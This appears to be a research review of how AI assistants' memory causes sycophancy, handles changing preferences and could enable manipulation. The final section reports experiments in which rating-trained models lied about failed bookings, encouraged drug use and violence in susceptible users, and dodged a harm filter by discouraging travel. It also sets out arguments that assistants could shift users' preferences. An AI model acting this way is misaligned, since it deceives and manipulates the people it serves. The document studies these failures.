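Memory caused many of the failures, since failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers swapped the memories between cases. But the drop also shows how much the results depend on pairing a question with memories likely to distort the answer. Most everyday questions won't come with such memories, so users will get bad answers far less often than the headline rates.

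*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much sycophancy memory adds. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement from an assistant, each tailored to an invented person. Fourteen models answered each message with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. The researchers counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim didn't deserve it.

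Adding a user's profile raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and the effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the question. Without any profile, rates of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it had a profile. The tests used invented people and messages that encouraged agreement, so these figures may not match ordinary use.

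There is less evidence on newer models. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on personalisation tasks, and the best setups scored only about 53%. That score combines avoiding unwanted personalisation with other skills such as making recommendations, so it doesn't show how often the models used memory when they shouldn't have.

### What happened with real chats

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations between 38 students in the United States and a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini. The students asked it their everyday questions for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"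 The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

The models answered with no context, with a student's full chats, or with a profile distilled from those chats. The table shows how often they were sycophantic without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added to that rate.

| Model | No context | Full chats | Profile |
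|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. But the profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the increase. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated, computer-generated conversations added 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

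The students also rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, wrote each explanation with and without access to the student's chats. On average, the chats made no significant difference. But when a model could accurately infer a student's politics from the chats, its explanations moved closer to the student's views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A student might not notice this, because an explanation can match their views without any explicit agreement.

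Jain and colleagues made the profiles with a simple prompt-based method from earlier research, and commercial systems may work differently. The sample was also small and included only students. Still, GPT 5.1's results show that a model can have a user's profile without becoming more sycophantic.

### How a correction gets lost

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) traced much of the sycophancy problem to the step that turns a conversation into memory entries. Their benchmark, MIST, has 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, models simulated an earlier chat in which a user expressed a plausible mistake and an assistant replied. The model being tested then answered the question with no history, with the full chat, or with entries that a commercial memory system had extracted from the chat. The sycophancy rate is the share of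 questions that a model answered correctly without history but answered with the user's mistake when given the chat or the memory entries.

On the moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% with the full chat. With the memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep, it was 41.2%, 34.3% and 18.1%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. Models may treat a moral view as a preference they should respect, although the researchers chose moral questions on which most people agree.

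Mem0 reduced each moral conversation to one or two short entries. It tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction, so how firmly the assistant had disagreed made little difference. The sycophancy rate was 43.7% after a supportive assistant and 42.1% after a critical one. With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant says, the rate was lower after a critical assistant (15.7%) than after a supportive one (24.8%).

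When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped from 42.1% to 6.9%. A memory system can therefore record a change of mind if the user states it. But many people read a correction and close the chat without replying, and the system may then store only their original mistake.

Correct memories improved answers. When the user's stored claim was right, models that had first answered wrongly switched to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases and 38% to 43% of science cases. The moral figures probably rest on few questions, since models seldom got moral questions wrong without history. Models seem to follow a memory whether or not it is true, which is dangerous when the user is wrong or someone else has planted the entry.

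Lost corrections don't fully explain the sycophancy, because simply labeling text as memories also seems to make models more deferential. When Bensal and colleagues gave models the full chat for the moral questions, the sycophancy rate was 21.4% with the chat presented as a set of memories and 12.6% with the same text presented with a minimal prompt.

Xiang and colleagues found that models also misuse memories after a system has retrieved the right ones. In tests of three memory systems with Qwen3-8B, a small model, 61% to 62% of errors occurred even though the system had retrieved the right memories. Giving a model the full earlier dialogue didn't prevent this either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of factual questions correctly without memory, 62% with the full dialogue, and 56% to 63% with various memory systems.

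### Keeping both sides of the conversation

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. The first warned the model that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions. The second made the system extract entries from the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The third replaced the entries with a short prose summary that recorded who had said what. They also tested recall of facts from long conversations, to check that the changes didn't make the memory less useful.

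| Version | Sycophancy on moral questions | Correct answers on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's messages | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as Mem0's entries, so keeping more text doesn't explain why they did better. In a separate test, changing the summaries' length had no consistent effect on sycophancy. A summary's content seems to matter more than its length. A summary that left out the assistant's reply would probably have the same problem as Mem0's entries.

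Neither of the better versions is ready for a real product. To include the assistant's messages, the researchers had to label them as the user's, and the system often recorded the mistake and its correction as one confused opinion held by the user. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so contradictions would build up over time. Even with the best version, the assistant was sycophantic about twice as often as it was with the full chat, where the rate was 6.1% in the same tests.

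### Filtering and sorting memories

A system could also show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. As they raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant had in effect stopped using its memory.

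Having another model select the memories was less drastic. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, probably because the remembered belief that misleads the model is often about the subject of the question. If a user asks about the Great Wall, for example, a filter that looks for relevant memories will keep an entry about the Great Wall.

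Instructions to the model involve a similar trade-off. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary, both kinds of misuse fell, but so did helpful use. A more specific prompt, refined automatically using examples of failures, gave a better balance. Its instructions were to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a general warning to use memory only when appropriate made performance on personalised tasks 13% to 21% worse. Asking the model "Are you sure?" was worse still, and generally reinforced answers that memory had already distorted, so users can't rely on that question to correct an answer they suspect is biased.

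*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on PersistBench with every memory kept but sorted under headings such as health, employment and finance. The best version let the sorting model add its own headings, such as family. It reduced leakage for all seven models, by 8.8 percentage points on average from a starting rate of 56.2%. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. A similarity threshold of 50% cut leakage further, to 24.4%, but raised those failures to 71.3%.

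Sorting memories by heading is therefore an easy way to reduce leakage, though a lot remains, and sycophancy stayed at around 95%. Sorting works less well for memories that belong under several headings, such as an illness that forced someone to change jobs. Hannoon and colleagues tested lists of at most 16 memories, whereas a long-term user may have hundreds.

### "X" or "the user said X"?

A heading shows the model what an entry is about, but not whether it is true. This hardly matters for "is vegetarian", because users are the best authority on their own diet. But "The Great Wall is visible from space" is a claim about the world, and the model may treat an entry in that form as evidence.

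The simplest fix is to write "the user said that the Great Wall is visible from space". Bensal and colleagues' warning did something similar for all memories at once, and it cut sycophancy from 41.0% to 26.5%. The summaries that included the assistant's side cut it to 12.8%. This suggests that attribution helps, but that the entry should also include any correction. For example:

"On 3 May the user said that antibiotics cure colds. The assistant explained that antibiotics don't work against viruses. The user didn't respond to this."

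If the user later accepts the correction, the system should update or delete the entry. Many mistaken beliefs aren't worth storing. The one about the Great Wall would rarely improve a later answer, but the one about antibiotics could help the assistant explain things better the next time the user has a cold. Pulipaka and colleagues also consider it most effective to keep inappropriate memories from being stored or reused indiscriminately.

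The assistant's own guesses should also be labelled as guesses. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) found that 12 models went beyond the evidence in 35% to 49% of the personalised claims they made about users. The rate was 27% for concrete tasks such as choosing a gift and 59% for imaginative ones such as describing the user's flat. If a system saves these guesses as facts, later answers will build on them. It is safer to record "asked for bands like Nirvana" than "likes Nirvana", and to note where each entry came from, when the system made it and what it was based on.

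Careful wording can't prevent all sycophancy. The profiles in Jain and colleagues' study came from everyday chats and the disputes from strangers on Reddit, so the models weren't just repeating a stored opinion about who was right. For questions like "Was I wrong?", it may be better to leave the profile out, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest for tasks that call for correction or disagreement. Users can do this themselves with a temporary chat, as long as it also turns off personalisation.

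## What should happen when the user changes?

A carefully worded entry can still go out of date. Suppose a user told an assistant in March that they were vegetarian, and in September asks how to grill mackerel. The entry was accurate when the assistant saved it and may still be. One request for a recipe is weak evidence for changing it.

### Four reasons to ask for mackerel

If the recipe is for the user rather than a guest, at least four things could explain the request. They look the same in the conversation log but call for different edits.

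| What happened | Example | What memory should contain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A fact expired | The user gave up meat and fish for six months, and the six months are over | Nothing about the diet, or a note that it ended |
| A preference changed | The user has decided to eat fish from now on | "Eats fish but not meat", with the date of the change |
| A mood passed through | The user is sick of lentils this evening | "Is vegetarian", unchanged |
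| The preference depends on the setting | The user eats fish on holiday by the sea but not at home | Both preferences, each with its setting |

Researchers call a change over time in what a user wants preference drift, and it can be sudden or gradual. *CAPTURE* (2026), a benchmark with 480 simulated users, includes changes that happen in a single event, changes that emerge over three to five pieces of evidence, and users who switch back and forth between two earlier preferences. It also includes users who hold two preferences at once, each in a different part of life. The systems being tested aren't told which of these patterns a user follows, and a real assistant wouldn't be either.

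An assistant can easily read too much into a user's mood. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional support app for two weeks, and eight said it misjudged how strongly they felt. One explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad". An assistant that saved "is angry with colleagues" after such a chat would record a temporary mood as a lasting trait.

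The assistant can usually answer without deciding whether the user has changed. It can give the mackerel recipe and leave the entry as it is. As with a peanut allergy, wrongly keeping a restriction usually does less harm than wrongly dropping it.

### Five ways to update an entry

The simplest method is overwriting. The system compares each new statement with the stored ones and replaces any that describe the same fact. This keeps the store small and free of contradictions. But if the system replaces "is vegetarian" because the user wanted fish one evening, it loses the original entry and any record that it existed. A single entry also can't hold different preferences for home and holidays unless the system records when each applies.

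A system can instead keep dated versions of each fact. In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe their company's memory product, which gives each fact four dates: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it and when the system marked it as out of date. Suppose Zep has stored "is vegetarian" and the user says on 20 September, "I started eating fish in August." Zep records the new fact as true from August and entered on 20 September. A language model then compares it with related facts, and if it finds a contradiction with "is vegetarian", the system sets the end of the old fact to August.

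The old fact should stay in the store. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a question about where a user lived in February, which Zep can still answer after the user has moved. But when two facts conflict, Zep always prioritizes the newer one, so a careless remark about one dinner could cause it to mark a true entry as outdated. Because the entry is still stored, the system could restore it.

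An expiry date works when the end is known in advance, as with a flight or a six-month diet. Most preferences have no such date. If the system guesses one, it will delete some entries that are still true and keep others long after they stop being true.

Decay lowers an entry's rank as it ages. A common version adds a bonus for recency to the similarity between the entry and the request:

score = similarity + λ × d^age

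Here λ sets how much recency counts, and d is a number slightly below 1. Suppose λ is 0.3, d is 0.99 and age is in days. The memory "Is vegetarian" is 180 days old, has a similarity of 0.70 and scores about 0.75. "Asked for a mackerel recipe" is ten days old, has a similarity of 0.55 and scores about 0.82, so it ranks first. People rarely repeat things about themselves that haven't changed, so decay can lower the ranking of the most stable facts.

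The assistant can also ask, "Do you eat fish now, or is this a one-off?" The answer could show which of the four cases in the table applies. But an assistant that asked about every small inconsistency would be tiresome, and an agent working alone may have nobody to ask. Questions make the most sense when the evidence is ambiguous and a wrong guess would matter.

### Why the dates have to reach the model

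*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared several of these methods on facts about public figures and organisations that had changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The systems received the statements in date order and then answered 468 questions about what was current. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time, because the old and new statements both name the person in the question and match it about equally well.

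The table shows how often each method put the current fact first, and how often a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, then gave the right answer.

| Method | Current fact first | Right answers, no dates shown | Right answers, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, search by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Keep everything, put the newer of the two closest matches first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
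| Overwrite statements that look similar | 85.9% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Overwrite statements that contain the same full name | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Moving the newer fact to the top doubled the share of searches that ranked the current fact first, but it made the model's answers worse. The old fact was still in the results, and the model often used it. A second model, GLM-4.6, improved only slightly, from 61.1% to 67.7%. Showing the year of each statement almost removed the problem for both models. A system that keeps old versions of facts should therefore give the model their dates, for example "is vegetarian (March 2026)" and "eats fish (since August 2026)".

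Overwriting did well here partly because the statements repeated each person's full name. When later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone, the method that compares similarity fell from 85.9% to 51.3%, and the one that looks for full names fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. Overwriting can also delete too much. In Murshed's version of a system called ERASE, the smaller of two models deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention.

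A product can detect outdated facts but fail to use that information when it searches. In a test with 150 facts, Graphiti, the software beneath Zep, marked 157 of 179 outdated statements as no longer valid. But its default search ignored those marks and put the current fact first only 34.7% of the time. This rose to 83.3% when Murshed ranked the valid facts first. An earlier release of Mem0 had a step for revising old entries, but Murshed found no such step in a later one.

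A cyclist has one team at a time, and public records show when it changed. A diet is less clear-cut, and Murshed left out cases where it is uncertain whether a new statement replaces an old one. The results are good evidence about how a system handles a change it has already recognised, but they provide little evidence about whether it could tell a lasting change in diet from a one-off meal of mackerel.

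### From stated changes to implied ones

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 500 questions that tests five abilities, including handling "knowledge updates", or changes in a user's personal information. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on 97 of the questions with short chat histories. It answered 58% correctly, while the same model answered 92% correctly when it read the whole history. They noticed that ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chat went on. The 58% covers all kinds of question, not just knowledge updates, and both the model and the memory design are now old.

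*BeliefShift* (2026) criticizes LongMemEval for assuming that a fact stays true forever once a user states it. This is unfair, since LongMemEval includes questions about updates, but the criticism is stronger for opinions. In 2025, PersonaMem followed LongMemEval with long histories in which events change some of the user's preferences. But as Li, Paranjape and colleagues point out in *HorizonBench* (2026), PersonaMem doesn't include the user's previous preference among the possible answers. A wrong answer could therefore mean that the model forgot what the user said, or that it remembered but failed to update.

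Newer benchmarks test changes that the user never announces. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier memory without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later having broken a leg. The model then faces three requests in separate tests:

- whether the user still commutes by bicycle
- a maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day"
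- a commuting plan for the week, with no mention of the bicycle or the leg

The best model got 55.2% right overall. Models often answered as if an outdated assumption in the request were still true, and they had difficulty inferring that a change in one part of a person's life affected another.

Some of the intended answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is meant to conclude that the user has left Portland. But the user could be on holiday. The broken leg is also temporary, so the assistant should stop suggesting the bicycle for now but keep the entry about cycling.

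### How much do models cling to old preferences?

HorizonBench has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. Some of these users' preferences change after a life event. For example, a woman who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but she doesn't say so when she mentions the job. The model has to choose the reply that suits her now, and one of the wrong replies suits her old preference.

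The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Failure to update accounts for only a small part of these low scores. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history, which made the whole test hard. On average, models were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Their wrong answers matched the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if mistakes were spread evenly. All 25 models showed both patterns, so the failure to update seems real. It was more pronounced in a version of the test with shorter histories, where the gap was 5.7 points and 47.7% of wrong answers matched the old preference.

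GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did no better when Li and colleagues gave them only the relevant conversations instead of the full history, scoring 27.0% and 58.0% on 200 questions. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. This is a good argument for asking the user, whose reply would provide that sentence.

Search did badly because a user who talks about a new job doesn't mention the preference it has changed. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1%. A note-taking agent told to record changed preferences also did worse than the same models reading the conversations themselves. Notes can still help when the user's changes are easier to see. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes one user for whom a rewritten summary,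 with old tastes such as pork and spicy food crossed out, worked better than search, mostly because it included entries the search had failed to retrieve.

An assistant that learned to infer a new preference from every life event would often be wrong. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to name six preferences that a planned new experience might affect. The participants rated these before the event and again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Smaller changes may be common, and ratings can move for other reasons. But large shifts across several preferences were the exception, even though people had picked the ones most likely to change. In the benchmark, by contrast, 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. When a user starts a new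 job, the assistant should ask how they now like to receive advice before rewriting their profile.

### Corrections that did not last

An assistant can also soon forget a change that the user has told it about. Quan and colleagues tested an app called PAIR, which wrote a summary of up to 150 words after each evening session. The summary was meant to include recurring worries, the user's corrections, and how earlier advice had worked out. The 19 participants completed 1,093 sessions in 14 days.

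Six participants said in interviews that the PAIR app took in their feedback. Nine said their corrections didn't last or that they had eventually stopped correcting it. One had to repeat a correction two or three times before it had an effect. Another found that PAIR treated an event from three days earlier as current, even after being told otherwise.

PAIR also relied too heavily on some early information. One participant had mentioned occasional activities in the first interview, and the app kept treating them as regular habits. It stored that interview as a separate description of the user and supplied it in later sessions, which may be why newer evidence had so little effect. Corrections had to share a short summary with other information.

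The study was small and brief, and its participants were aged 18 to 33, so it can't show how often corrections fail in mainstream assistants. But it suggests that when a user corrects an entry, the system should change that entry and everything derived from it. If the system only notes elsewhere that the user disagreed, the old version could return. Quan and colleagues likewise recommend updating related summaries and checking in later conversations that the old assumption has gone.

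### January's request and June's

All of this assumes the assistant should follow the user's latest preference once it knows what that is. Suppose a user says in January, "I gamble too much. If I ask about betting, talk me out of it", and the assistant saves the request. In June, the user asks the assistant to delete it. An ordinary memory system would treat this as an update and follow the newer request, even though the user made the January request with such a moment in mind.

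Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that request and order fast food. The paper's main point is that the assistant may have helped to change her mind.

Suppose a company trains an assistant to earn the highest total satisfaction over many conversations, with the user judging each one at the time. In simplified form, the total is

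U = r(θ₁, a₁) + r(θ₂, a₂) + … + r(θₙ, aₙ)

where aₜ is what the assistant does in conversation t, θₜ is the user's outlook at that point, and r is how satisfied someone with that outlook would be. The assistant's actions can affect later values of θ. If some outlooks are easier to satisfy than others, the assistant can raise U by moving the user towards them. Nobody has to intend this, because the training rewards whatever raises the total.

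In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100, so his total is positive from the third onwards. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple model in which the user has two possible outlooks and can change permanently from one to the other. If the user's average satisfaction after the change would be higher than the best possible average without it, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy causes the change.

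Alice's assistant might learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She would end up content, but her earlier self would have been horrified. An assistant could similarly spend the spring making the gambler's worries seem exaggerated. It would then have partly caused the request in June, so the request would be poor evidence of what the gambler would have wanted without the assistant's influence.

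Training on shorter stretches of conversation removes some of these incentives, because there is less time for changing someone to increase the system's reward. But even a system optimized only one step ahead has an incentive to use clickbait, which wins attention immediately and loses trust later. This argument is about what a training objective rewards, and its examples are deliberately simple. Only experiments can show whether real assistants manipulate people this way.

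### Which self should the assistant serve?

One answer is to follow the user's past preferences and keep discouraging the gambling. This seems to give the assistant no reason to change the user's mind. But it could hold someone for years to a request they made in a week of guilt, even if they now only want to join an office sweepstake. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

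Following present preferences means deleting the entry in June. This respects the person who is making the request and has to live with the result. The objection is that it rewards an assistant for producing preferences that are easy to satisfy. It also lets the user decide at what may be their weakest moment.

A more attractive standard is reflective preference, or what the user would want when calm, well informed and free from undue influence. But nobody can consult that version of the user, so in practice the company or its model would have to decide which preferences count as reflective. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the gambler's reflective self would keep the entry.

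Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a serious flaw in each. Their most cautious proposal lets an assistant act only in ways that every version of the user would consider at least as good as having no assistant. For the gambler, this may rule out almost everything, since the June self objects to discouragement and the January self objects to help with betting. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a complete theory.

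Unlike an ordinary preference, the January request is about how to treat a later preference. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences can't be expressed directly in their model. An assistant can learn them by asking in January: "If you later ask me to forget this, should I do it at once or wait a day?" If the user chooses to wait, then in June the assistant can show them what they said in January, wait a day and delete the entry. If they never agreed to a delay, it should remind them once and delete the entry immediately. Immediate deletion will sometimes help a person relapse, but delaying without the user's agreement lets a company keep a record of someone's gambling problem against their will, based on its own guess about who they really are.

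The assistant should also find out what the user wants removed. Someone who shares an account with a partner may want the record of their gambling deleted but still want help avoiding it. In that case, the assistant could replace the entry with "don't suggest betting", which doesn't reveal the reason.

### Keeping people as they were

A profile can make it harder for a user to change even without any such conflict. If an assistant suggests only vegetarian restaurants, the user will choose among vegetarian restaurants, and those choices will seem to confirm the profile. Asking again from time to time may not be enough. Carroll and colleagues point out that people whose preferences a system has locked in may repeat them when it checks. This matters little with food, because the user also eats at home and with friends. It matters more for an entry such as "is bad at maths", if the assistant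 simplifies every explanation and the user never tries anything harder. An assistant can weaken this feedback loop by sometimes offering something outside the profile.

Dated versions help an assistant recognise that someone has changed, but they also keep a record of what used to be true of that person. "Vegetarian until August 2026" is harmless, and it explains why last year's meal plans contain no fish. Someone who has left a religion may object to a similar entry about their faith. For sensitive subjects, the assistant should delete the old version when it saves the new one, unless the user asks to keep it.

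## Can memory be used to manipulate the user?

An entry such as "gambles too much" can help an assistant talk a user out of a bet, but it would be just as useful to someone who wanted to sell the user one.

Manipulation here means influence that works by exploiting a person's weakness or by hiding something they would want to know. Persuasion offers reasons the person can examine and reject, and helpful tailoring adapts an answer to what the person is trying to do. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user is paying off debts and worries about what colleagues think, and the user asks which car to buy. Leaving out cars they can't afford is tailoring. Arguing that a used car would be better value is persuasion, even if the user wanted a new one. Telling the user that colleagues are sure to notice an old car, in order to sell a newer one, is manipulation. That remark would probably fail if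 the assistant explained why it had mentioned the colleagues, so a rough test for manipulation is whether the influence still works once the user knows how it works. The test isn't perfect, since flattery can work even on people who see through it.

An assistant can learn to manipulate users in training, even if nobody intends it. A company can also exploit what its assistant remembers, and an outsider can add something to the assistant's memory that the user never said.

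### Learning to target susceptible users

In theory, training an assistant to satisfy users can reward it for changing them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what models learn from such training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other models played the users and rated Llama's replies with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained Llama on those ratings, collected new ones, and repeated the process.

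When all the simulated users' ratings rewarded bad conduct, the model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted approval. When a booking failed, the model told the user that the booking had succeeded. When a user was unsure whether to start a habit such as smoking, it left out the dangers.

Most real users wouldn't reward this, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with as few as 2% of users susceptible. Background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the text didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

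A memory profile could supply the same kind of background in a real product. ChatGPT's saved entries have included one user's fear of failure and another's loneliness. But an assistant may not need such explicit entries. If users who chat after midnight tend to reward a certain kind of reply, the assistant could learn to give that reply when a profile mentions late nights. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about them.

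Targeting is also hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking test the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from travelling instead, for example by questioning the weather in New York.

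These results show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show that any commercial assistant does it. The users were simulated, and the models were small by current standards, though the researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which in theory should make the manipulation worse, but the training was unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly.

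The closest real case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The company later said it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The episode supports the concern about training on ratings but doesn't show targeting of individual users, because the flattery was general.

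### Does knowing someone make an argument more persuasive?

Memory would be a powerful tool for manipulation if personal information made models much more persuasive. Two large experiments seem to disagree about this.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates with either another person or GPT-4, on topics that varied in how strongly people tended to feel about them. Some opponents received personal information about the participant. According to Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*, this information covered gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation.

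With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would move towards its side by 81.2% compared with human opponents. If the two would otherwise be equally likely to win, this makes GPT-4's chance of being the more persuasive

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%

The study's best-known figure, 64.4%, is the chance that GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater, leaving out ties. It doesn't mean GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive", as Gizmodo put it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* gives a 95% confidence interval of 26.0% to 160.7% for the increase in the odds, which corresponds to a chance of about 56% to 72%. Without the information, GPT-4 did about as well as the human debaters.

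The second experiment, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, was much larger. In three studies, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information:

- adding the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it to the model's instructions
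- training the model on conversations that included these and nine facts such as age, gender and party
- using a second model, trained on the same information, to pick the most persuasive reply

On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a model can mislead people without any information about them.

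Hackenburg and colleagues provide the better evidence on what personal information adds, because they compared models that had it with models that didn't. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares GPT-4 with personal information to people, so it also reflects how well GPT-4 argues in general. Their study was also much smaller, and its result is compatible with a modest effect. A few facts about a stranger probably do little to make a short political argument more persuasive.

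Personal information could still have a large effect on a few people even if its average effect is small. If it moved 2% of people by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would be 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. There is no evidence that this happened in their experiment, but Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat this kind of minority differently.

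Neither experiment tested months of accumulated memory. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies averaged nine minutes. An assistant with a long history might know which arguments had worked on the user before, whose opinion they trust and when they tend to give in. It could also return to a subject many times. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, so repeated conversations might build on one another, though their effects may not simply add up. Political opinions may also be harder to change than a decision about which loan to take, and participants had no reason to trust the model as they might trust an assistant they had used for a year.

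### Advertising

Companies can profit from memory by using it to choose ads, which doesn't require an especially persuasive model. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company can use memories and past chats to choose ads if the user has both memory and ad personalisation switched on. Users can switch off this use separately. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, not chats or memories.

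*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a stricter arrangement in August, in which ads would use only the current topic, general location and device type until the user opted in to personalisation. The article doesn't name a region, so it may describe places where personalised ads hadn't yet begun.

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see on its platforms. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots. Users can adjust their ad preferences but can't opt out, according to Fortune's *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025). The change didn't apply in the UK, the EU or South Korea, as *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes.

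| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Do chats inform ads? | Yes, on plans with ads | Yes, in most regions |
| Do memories? | Yes, if the user's settings allow it | Meta's announcement covers AI chats but doesn't mention saved memories separately |
| Sensitive topics | No ads near personal health, mental health or politics | Conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership don't inform ads |
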